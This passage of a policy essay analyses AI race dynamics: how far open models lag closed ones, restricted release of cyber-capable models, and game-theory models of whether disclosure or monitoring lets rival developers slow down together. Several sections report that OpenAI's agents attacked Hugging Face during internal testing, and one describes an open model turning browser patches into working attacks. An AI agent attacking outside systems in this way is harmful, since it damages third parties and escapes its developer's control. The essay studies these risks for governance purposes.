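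AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch's October figure is at the long end of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

All these figures have errors, which run in both directions. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may make them perform worse. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably rates them slightly too low. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the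 strongest closed American models.

The lag also overstates what secrecy achieves. Closed developers may be ahead partly because they have more computing power, an advantage they would keep even if they published all their methods. But the lag would be longer if it counted models that companies have not yet released.

Four to seven months is close to the six months Bostrom imagined a developer spending on safety. But a company's nearest rivals are usually other closed developers. In Epoch AI's May data, the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in February 2026 scored within 1.4 points of one another, less than the uncertainty in each score, while the average gap between closed and open models was 8 points. If one of the three companies had paused for six months, the other two would probably have passed it well before any open-weight developer did. Keeping methods from open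 developers therefore does little to help a company pause without being overtaken, though it can still delay misuse.

### Restricted access and public warnings

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the public could learn roughly what the model could do without being able to use it for an attack.

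This avoids one of the dangers of a hidden project, since governments and companies know they have something to prepare for. It also gives defenders time to repair flaws first, like Delaney and Acharya's adaptation buffer. AISI likewise describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders to prepare. If open models needed four to seven months to match those of April 2026, that time ended between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open developers can repeat jumps that large.

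Restricting access makes the model harder to imitate, because fewer customers can collect its answers. The company still has to guard the weights. The announcement may also speed up rediscovery, because competitors learn from it that the effort is worthwhile.

Defenders also need more than early access to restricted models. A company could use one to find a flaw first and still expose its users if it published the repair before they could install it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment using security repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned those repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

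Some defenders will not be on the list of approved users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this overstates the benefit, because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently leaves out open ones. If so, it misses the models whose developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot restrict access after release.

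### Do hidden systems escape correction?

Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy about how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how the field came to agree with him. Hiding a design can make an attack harder, but relying on it is a mistake because designers become overconfident and outsiders cannot point out their errors.

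The American standards agency NIST, for example, chooses encryption methods through public competitions. Entrants must publish full descriptions of their methods, which researchers around the world then try to break. Someone who finds a flaw in a working system usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then tells the public. These practices improve security only if qualified people look for flaws and the maker repairs the ones they find.

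Much of this applies to AI safeguards and safety tests. Outsiders may be especially useful here because, according to Bostrom, developers get less objective feedback on a system's safety than on its abilities, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

The comparison is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. When researchers report an ordinary software flaw, the maker can repair it, and the report becomes harmless once users have installed the repair. But a model's ability to find such flaws is a skill, often used for good purposes, and the developer cannot remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. Defenders would have to repair all the software that the model could attack. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI, because its weaknesses are also hard to fix.

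Kerckhoffs also assumed that users would keep a key secret, even if everyone knew the design. Weights are a bit like a key, since a company can publish a lot about a model and still keep others from running it by withholding the weights. But someone whose key is stolen can change it so that the old one no longer works, and a company can't do that with stolen weights.

Hall and colleagues identify other differences between AI and computer security. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private information, so outsiders may not be able to examine the model fully without exposing that information. Someone who finds that a model has memorised such data has no clear rule for whether to warn the developer, the data's owner or the people it describes. Publishing the measures used to train or judge a model may also make them easier to game, and Hall and colleagues know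 of no good equivalent in computer security.

### Could better security make the race worse?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each improvement in protecting model weights could make racing a little more attractive. Nobody would gain much by paying to train a model that anyone could then steal. But if theft were impossible, the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would invest more to be first.

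One problem with this, noted in the post, is that investors had just given OpenAI $40 billion to build AGI even though states could probably steal models from any of the leading companies. Bostrom's paper suggests some explanations. Copying takes time, so even an inventor who hides nothing has a period without competition, and can also profit from related assets such as a support business. Similarly, an AI company has customers and data centres that a thief would not get by stealing the weights. If investors already spend this much when theft is possible, somewhat better security may not change their plans much.

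Security measures also slow down the company that adopts them. Aschenbrenner says this is one reason companies neglect security, since a measure that slowed one company by 10% could put it behind competitors that went without. He wants all American companies to accept the delay together. Theft shrinks the leader's lead and, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, probably makes competitors more hostile to each other.

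So security could make racing either better or worse, and the argument that it makes racing worse depends on an incentive that is hard to see in what investors have done. That argument also leaves out misuse, and *Hot Take* concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. Still, extreme security measures could drive conscientious scientists out of a careful project, leaving it more secure but possibly less safe.

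### Whose permission?

If companies keep the best models closed, they also decide who may study them. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier". He agrees that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but thinks a few companies should not decide who can do advanced research. His main concern about Anthropic's policy on training competing models was that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks secrecy makes mistakes harder to find.

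This objection applies more to some kinds of secrecy than others. A company can lock up its weights and still admit outside researchers, publish its test results and let customers build competing products. Wasil and colleagues point out that companies can choose what to share and with whom. But a company that chooses its researchers has an obvious interest in avoiding the most critical ones. Wasil and colleagues accept that their case for withholding information depends on the leading companies being relatively responsible. If those companies are not, concentrating power in them could be undesirable.

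Konwinski supports openness within limits. He proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could work with advanced models and large amounts of computing power. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, so its researchers might still need a company's permission to study the most capable models.

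## Is a race safer when each side knows how far ahead the other is?

A company that publishes a model's test scores informs its rivals as well as the public. A rival that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners, since it has little chance of winning anyway, but one that learns it is almost level may cut more. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out which reaction matters more. In the main game-theory models, developers either reveal how capable they are only to each other or keep it secret, and they never share weights or methods.

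### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins, and the outcome depends only on its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

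For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.6 has a performance of 0.9. If it wins, the risk of disaster is 40%. A rival with capability 1.2 can beat it only by choosing a safety level below 0.3.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

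Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes µ as how hard the AI is to build relative to how hard it is to make fully safe.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on whether capabilities are public (everyone knows everyone's), private (each team knows only its own) or unknown (teams don't even know their own).

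### How much safety can the leader afford?

Suppose two teams' capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The trailing team has to make up the gap, so it can overtake only with safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the trailing team. Conceding is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's system works with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

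The rival therefore gains by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at the maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to reduce its own safety and overtake.

When enmity (e) is 1, a gap of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. A gap of 0.8 lowers the risk to 20%. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. At e = 0.5, a gap of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and any gap of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

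When teams keep their capabilities private, each has to guess whether its rival is weaker. A strong team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners mostly makes its win riskier, while a weak team has less to lose by cutting them.

To find the exact balance, suppose both teams choose safety in proportion to their capability, s = kx, and one considers reducing its safety by a small amount c. The cut does harm if the team would have won anyway, which has probability x/µ, so the expected loss is cx/µ. The cut also lets the team beat a slightly more capable rival. Performance rises by 1 − k for each unit of capability, so the extra chance of winning is c/((1 − k)µ), and each such win is worth e × s more than losing. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), so s = x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1.

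The stronger team still wins under this rule. A badly prepared system therefore wins only when both teams are weak.

If teams don't even know their own capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the same reasoning gives s = µ/(2e), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues found this ignorance to be the safest condition. They thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. This assumption fits frontier developers poorly in 2026, because they can test their own models and compare them with rivals' released ones.

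### When does publicity help?

The risk depends on enmity and on the range of capabilities. These are the average risks for two teams, from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| Enmity, e | Maximum capability, µ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 3/16 (19%) | 11/48 (23%) |

In the top row, the risk rises from 33% when teams' capabilities are private to 42% when they are public. The private figure comes from the average capability of the stronger of two teams, which is two-thirds of µ, or 4/3 here. Dividing by 1 + e gives an average safety of 2/3, and so a risk of 1/3. The public figure averages the risk over all possible gaps in capability, and narrow gaps are more likely than wide ones.

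In the middle row, publicity lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The public risk is the same as before because it depends only on the ratio of µ to e, and both have halved. The private risk is higher than before because weak teams are more common when µ is 1, and the fall in enmity only partly offsets this. When µ returns to 2 in the bottom row, publicity again raises the risk, despite the lower enmity. At e = 0.5, the two risks are equal when µ is about 1.67.

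Publicity does worse as µ grows because two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak. Doubling µ from an already high value cuts the chance that both teams fall below some fixed level to a quarter, but cuts the chance that they are within some small distance of each other only to about half.

So even without luck, it is only sometimes dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this and suggested encouraging teams to share more information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They also warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

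### What luck changes

In the 2013 model the better performer always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, let luck play a part. Their two competitors are states developing a dangerous military technology. If the states' performances are k₁ and k₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

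exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding. Suppose two states with public capabilities are level. If one makes a small cut in safety, c, its chance of winning rises by mc/4. Each extra win is worth e × s, so the state gains mces/4. But the cut also adds risk in the half of cases the state would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by c/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(m × e). With e = 1, the states choose complete safety at m = 2, safety of one-third at m = 6, and 0.1 at m = 20.

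Making capabilities public does the most harm in races that a tiny lead can settle. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard can gain little by taking risks and the leader has room to be careful, but states that discover a narrow gap cut back on safety to get ahead. This second effect is severe in such races, but it weakens quickly as luck becomes more important. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their behaviour changes more slowly as luck's role grows.

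With e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, the two risks are equal at m = 6. Public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones above that value and safer below it. The difference can be small even in a very decisive race. For the same e and µ, the 2013 formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are public or private. Decisiveness matters far more here, since the risk falls to zero in both cases as m approaches zero.

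### Does a wide gap really calm the laggard?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War examples. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented this build-up. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the gap was narrow, and the United States sped up its own satellite project.

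These examples show that both reactions can happen, but not how often each does. The missile case also involved deception, since the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A boast that rivals cannot check may be more dangerous than honest disclosure or silence.

How a laggard reacts may also depend on enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, finds that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version as finding that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high. A government that expects defeat to be ruinous may take more risks because it is behind.

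Some experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

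In an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. People were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. The effect of race position was fragile, however. Being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play after two safe choices in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

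These findings were exploratory and came after both of the researchers' preregistered predictions had failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The experiment did not compare public with private information, and a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that laggards will accept defeat, at least while they can still catch up.

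### How decisive is a small lead in 2026?

Small leads among released models have not lasted. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, and models typically held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also argues that the short lead over open models makes it hard to keep a market advantage without continuing to improve.

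This suggests that decisiveness is low so far, but temporary first place on an index is not the prize in the models. That prize might be control of a system that can automate AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that even a small lead at that stage would become insurmountable.

Researchers disagree about whether this would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts three views:

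- Automated research could compress years of progress into weeks or months.
- Progress from human-level to far superhuman AI could take years.
- Lasting bottlenecks could limit the pace no matter how much research AI does.

Shortages of data, computing power or experiments might be such bottlenecks. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

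To get a decisive advantage from winning, a company or country would also have to keep control of its own AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing makes this less likely, because it leads developers to work faster and less carefully. Developers who understood this would have less reason to cut corners, but those who believed that a small lead was decisive might cut them even if they were wrong.

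On present evidence, letting rivals know roughly how capable each other's models are seems more likely to reduce risk than to increase it. This could change if AI began to automate most AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion, and they advise more openness early in a race and more privacy late. That advice would be hard to follow because developers may not recognise the late stage when it arrives, and by then they may already have told rivals that they are almost level. The frequent changes of leader suggest that they would be close.

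### What if the loser's AI is dangerous too?

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits AI poorly. A model can do harm before anyone has won, as OpenAI's did on a small scale in the Hugging Face attack.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full disadvantage of slowing down while its precautions reduce only part of the risk. If the two states' safety is weighted equally and e = 1, states that don't know their own capabilities choose as little as half the safety they would have chosen if only the winner's counted. In simulations with public capabilities, risk was also higher when the loser's safety had more weight.

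*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) goes further and treats the trailing country's AI as an independent source of global catastrophe. Its baseline still assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one finishes its project, perhaps because the winner intervenes to stop the other. The winner-only assumption is stronger still, because it also ignores what the loser's system might do before the race ends.

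*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe can start at any laboratory and destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Each laboratory gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the paper's scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months. Gan does not present these numbers as forecasts.

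Gan's model also shows how sharing research findings differs from sharing test scores. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by doing research faster, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common limit. Bostrom expected open methods to make the race closer and more dangerous. The two differ on whether a developer can still pull slightly ahead. It can only if developers share late or hold something back, and Gan concedes that real releases are both late and incomplete.

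### Does safety always cost speed?

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, every unit of safety costs one unit of performance. Later work gives some support for this trade-off but makes it less rigid. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

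Gan also assumes that capability research, safety research and customer service compete for the same computing power, but that half of the baseline learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power. Safety work can also improve a product, because customers want an AI model that does what they ask. To the extent that such work pays for itself, a simple race model overstates the incentive to skip it.

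Precautions that take time are harder to combine with speed. In Gan's scenario, the racing laboratories have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making each devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, reduces this to 53.6%. Slowing them all to the coordinated pace reduces it to 4.1%, because they learn more about safety before reaching each new level of capability. The voluntary accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan doubts it will slow the race.

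The two models that compare public with private information also assume that a team can choose how safe its system is and knows exactly how safe that is. Kokotajlo's case for openness assumes instead that developers may wrongly believe a system is safe and that outsiders could find their mistakes. Teams in the two models never make such mistakes, so information about capabilities cannot help correct them. Even where the models imply that publicity provokes rivals, openness might be worth that harm if outside scrutiny made the systems much safer.

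### How much do rivals know now?

Real developers' situation is somewhere between public and private information. They can test each other's released models, but the results are imprecise. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about three months later, at 144.6, with overlapping 90% uncertainty ranges. A rival's internal models may also be well ahead of anything it has released.

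The simple models also have developers choose their level of safety only once, while real developers keep learning about one another throughout the race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) model rivals who respond to each other over time, so one side can hold back as long as the other does.

Some information provokes rivals more than a test score does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. It suggests publishing high-level summaries instead of detailed figures. Overseers could still tell that capabilities were growing faster, while rivals would learn less about how much computing power they had to match.

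## Can rivals slow down together if they cannot see each other's work?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, their July 2026 paper on why rivals who would all rather slow down might keep going. Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, opens with Amodei's later call for "pacing", which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances.

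In both papers, whether rivals can hold back together depends largely on how soon each finds out what the other is doing.

### A race that ends when both firms stop

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the leader's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have.

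Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops. If its rival has already stopped, a firm that continues alone would see its profit grow at some rate, but would also be exposed to the hazard. Once the hazard reaches that growth rate, the firm would rather stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the race always ends by this point. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will see it and have no reason to continue.

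For example, suppose a firm's profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is its own technology and y is its rival's. Advancing alone raises profit at the rate α. If α is 0.5 and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, the hazard reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time, and both firms stop then.

Perfect observation guarantees that the race ends, but later than even the firms would like. If β is 0.25, each firm's profit grows at only 0.25 while both advance, because each takes business from the other. If the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reaches 0.25, after about 2.3 units of time.

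Now suppose that news of a stop takes a random time to arrive. A firm that stops first stands still while its unsuspecting rival takes its customers and keeps the danger alive. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the hazard is constant and so high that both firms should stop immediately. They set it at 1, with α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1, which measures how much less a firm values later profits. Relative to a firm's current profit, these are the values of its options:

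| Course of events | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops alone and its rival never finds out | 0.74 |

Each firm would be more than eight times better off if both stopped. But if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, stopping first is worth less than 1.18. Each firm's best response to a rival that keeps racing is then to keep racing too, which makes disaster certain.

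This is the worst of several possible outcomes when detection is slow, because there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. With an average delay below 15, the race in this case ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Each firm still wants the other to stop first, so the race can run past the point where it would have ended under perfect observation. When detection is fast, this extra distance is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

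### When faster news makes stopping harder

So far each firm has known that the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. In this version, "trust" is a firm's belief that its rival is not that type.

If two firms are willing to stop, one can go first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news about what a rival is doing makes going first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. Waiting protects the firm's position if the rival is unwilling, and it adds only a little risk if the rival did stop, since the firm soon hears of it and stops too. When news is slow, waiting for proof means a long period of needless danger, which persuades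 firms to keep to the date.

With the same numbers as before, and each firm seeing about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, the results are as follows:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Outcome when both firms are in fact willing to stop |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 | Both can stop at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Neither ever stops, in any equilibrium |
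| Shorter than about 0.56 | One can stop first and the other will follow when it hears, and the chance that they race forever has an upper limit |

A moderate improvement in transparency thus rules out stopping together on an agreed date, and only a large improvement makes going first worthwhile. Faster news lowers the upper limit in the last row, but only to about 30% even if news is instantaneous. More trust would reduce it further, because doubling the odds that the rival is willing cuts the limit to a quarter.

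A belief of 8% counts as intermediate trust here only because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Nobody knows whether real developers are in the range where transparency hurts. But the reason it hurts does not depend on the exact numbers and applies to any agreement in which companies promise to stop on the same day. Such an agreement needs a way to discourage each company from waiting to see whether the others comply.

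Fudenberg and Koh point out that much of this depends on their assumptions. If firms could restart, a visible race would no longer be guaranteed to end, because a firm could not count on a stopped rival staying stopped. If existing technology remained dangerous after everyone had stopped, firms would be restrained by how fast the hazard is growing rather than by how high it is. A uniformly more dangerous technology would then make the race longer, since firms with little future left to protect have less to lose. Both possibilities matter for AI, because a company can resume training after a pause and the models it has already built can still do harm.

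### Pausing until safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for both. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits, and they remain exposed during a pause until the threshold catches up. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

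Assume that the hazard is some constant, h, at any distance above the threshold, and that profits depend on α and β as before. A firm that slows from 1 to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets back (1 − g)β, because it loses less business, so the net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). Whether firms will pace depends on how the hazard compares with these two costs:

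- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Even two firms that slowed down together would lose more growth than the added safety is worth to them.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not. A firm that got ahead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

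With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g, the rate at which safety advances, were 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms would give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, as well as making any given model safer. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

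In the middle range, both firms would generally prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. With α, β and g as above, a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh calculate what a leader gets if it slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get from racing throughout, so the leader races.

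An agreement to pace is also easier to reach before capabilities have outrun safety. Firms far above the threshold lose growth if they pause to let safety catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the other values unchanged, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would rather keep racing if safety would take more than about 0.085 units of time to catch up.

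### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm can always see the other's capability. In the last part of the paper, they suppose instead that a firm sees its rival's new internal model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed monitoring lag, L. Two firms start out pacing. If one secretly races, the other keeps pacing until the first of the hidden work is deployed, and then races forever. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps.

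The threat of an endless race discourages cheating, but a longer lag makes the threat weaker. To see how long a lag is tolerable, take α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate r of 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard h. The payoff from cheating is

1/a − exp(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b), with a = 1.5 + h and b = 2 + h.

Here a is the rate at which the cheater's expected profits shrink in value while its rival is still pacing. It equals the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheater's own growth, plus 0.5 for business lost to the rival's steady progress, plus the hazard. The rate once the rival is racing too is b, which is 0.5 higher than a because the cheater then loses business at a rate of 1 instead of 0.5. Cheating would be worth 1/b if the rival noticed at once and 1/a if it never noticed. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 1/2.5 = 0.4.

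With a hazard of 0.75, a is 2.25 and b is 2.75. A cheater's payoff is 0.364 if its rival notices at once, 0.380 with a lag of 0.1 and 0.418 with a lag of 0.5. The payoff reaches 0.4 at a lag of about 0.27, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*. Firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than L*.

| Hazard, h | Cheating, noticed at once | Cheating, never noticed | Pacing | Longest lag that allows pacing |
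|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.4 | Any |

In the top row, cheating is profitable even if the rival notices immediately, so no amount of transparency would sustain pacing. In the bottom row, cheating is unprofitable even if the rival never finds out, because the cheater is too likely to destroy its own profits. Transparency matters only between these extremes, and firms can tolerate more secrecy as the danger grows.

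The units of time are arbitrary. If one unit were a year, a hazard of 0.75 would mean a 53% chance of disaster during a year of racing, and a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms valued a dollar of next year's profit at about 5 cents today. So a lag of 0.27 does not mean three months, and we can't compare it with the gaps of about six months between some companies' internal and released models. The example does show that raising the hazard by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long.

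However short the lag, two evenly matched firms can still end up racing. If one slows down while the other races, the racing firm's technology still determines the danger, so the slower firm loses profit without making anyone safer. Firms will pace only if each can detect cheating soon enough and expects the other to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag before rivals learn of their progress by committing to reveal it before deployment, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. This would address a conflict between two safety measures, testing and openness to rivals. A company that tests a model for months before releasing it may catch more faults, but its rivals also wait longer to learn what the model can do. If an evaluator reported the model's capability early, the company could test for longer without lengthening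 the lag. Whether an evaluator could verify what it sees without giving away the technology is a separate problem.

### What these firms know that real ones do not

Both models have two identical firms. Fudenberg and Koh say their argument for why a fully visible race must end extends to more firms, but the critical lag result covers only two. At least three American companies and the Chinese developers are near the front. With several rivals, a company may not know which to watch, or may keep to the agreed pace and then find that a third company has not.

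A more serious problem is that the example assumes both firms know the hazard. In the example, a hazard of 0.4 makes racing inevitable and one of 1.2 makes secrecy harmless, so the firms' estimates of the danger matter more than what they can see of each other's work. Real developers disagree widely about that danger. A developer that put the hazard at 0.4 would have reason to race even if its rival put it at 0.9 and could see everything. Evidence that convinced both developers the danger was high could do more to slow them down than better monitoring would.

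The hidden-model result also assumes that an internal model is harmless until its developer deploys it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so this is not true of current systems. If hidden work is itself dangerous, a firm that cheats puts everyone at risk sooner, including itself. A firm that understood the danger would find cheating less attractive, but the harm could also come before anyone detected the cheating.

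The model assumes that detection is late but never wrong. Real monitors might see computing power shifted to customer service and mistake it for a secret training run. Under the strategy that sustains pacing, one such mistake would start a permanent race. A more forgiving strategy would make false alarms less damaging, but it would also punish real cheating less.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. This simplification probably makes pacing look harder than it is. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took account of the harm to everyone else.

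### How people behave when they can see everything

*To regulate or not* (2019) justified modelling AI races on the ground that there was not yet enough data. Experiments with volunteers can provide some data, although only about people playing for small rewards. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of people chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The experiment is useful here mainly because it shows how players responded to what they saw of each other.

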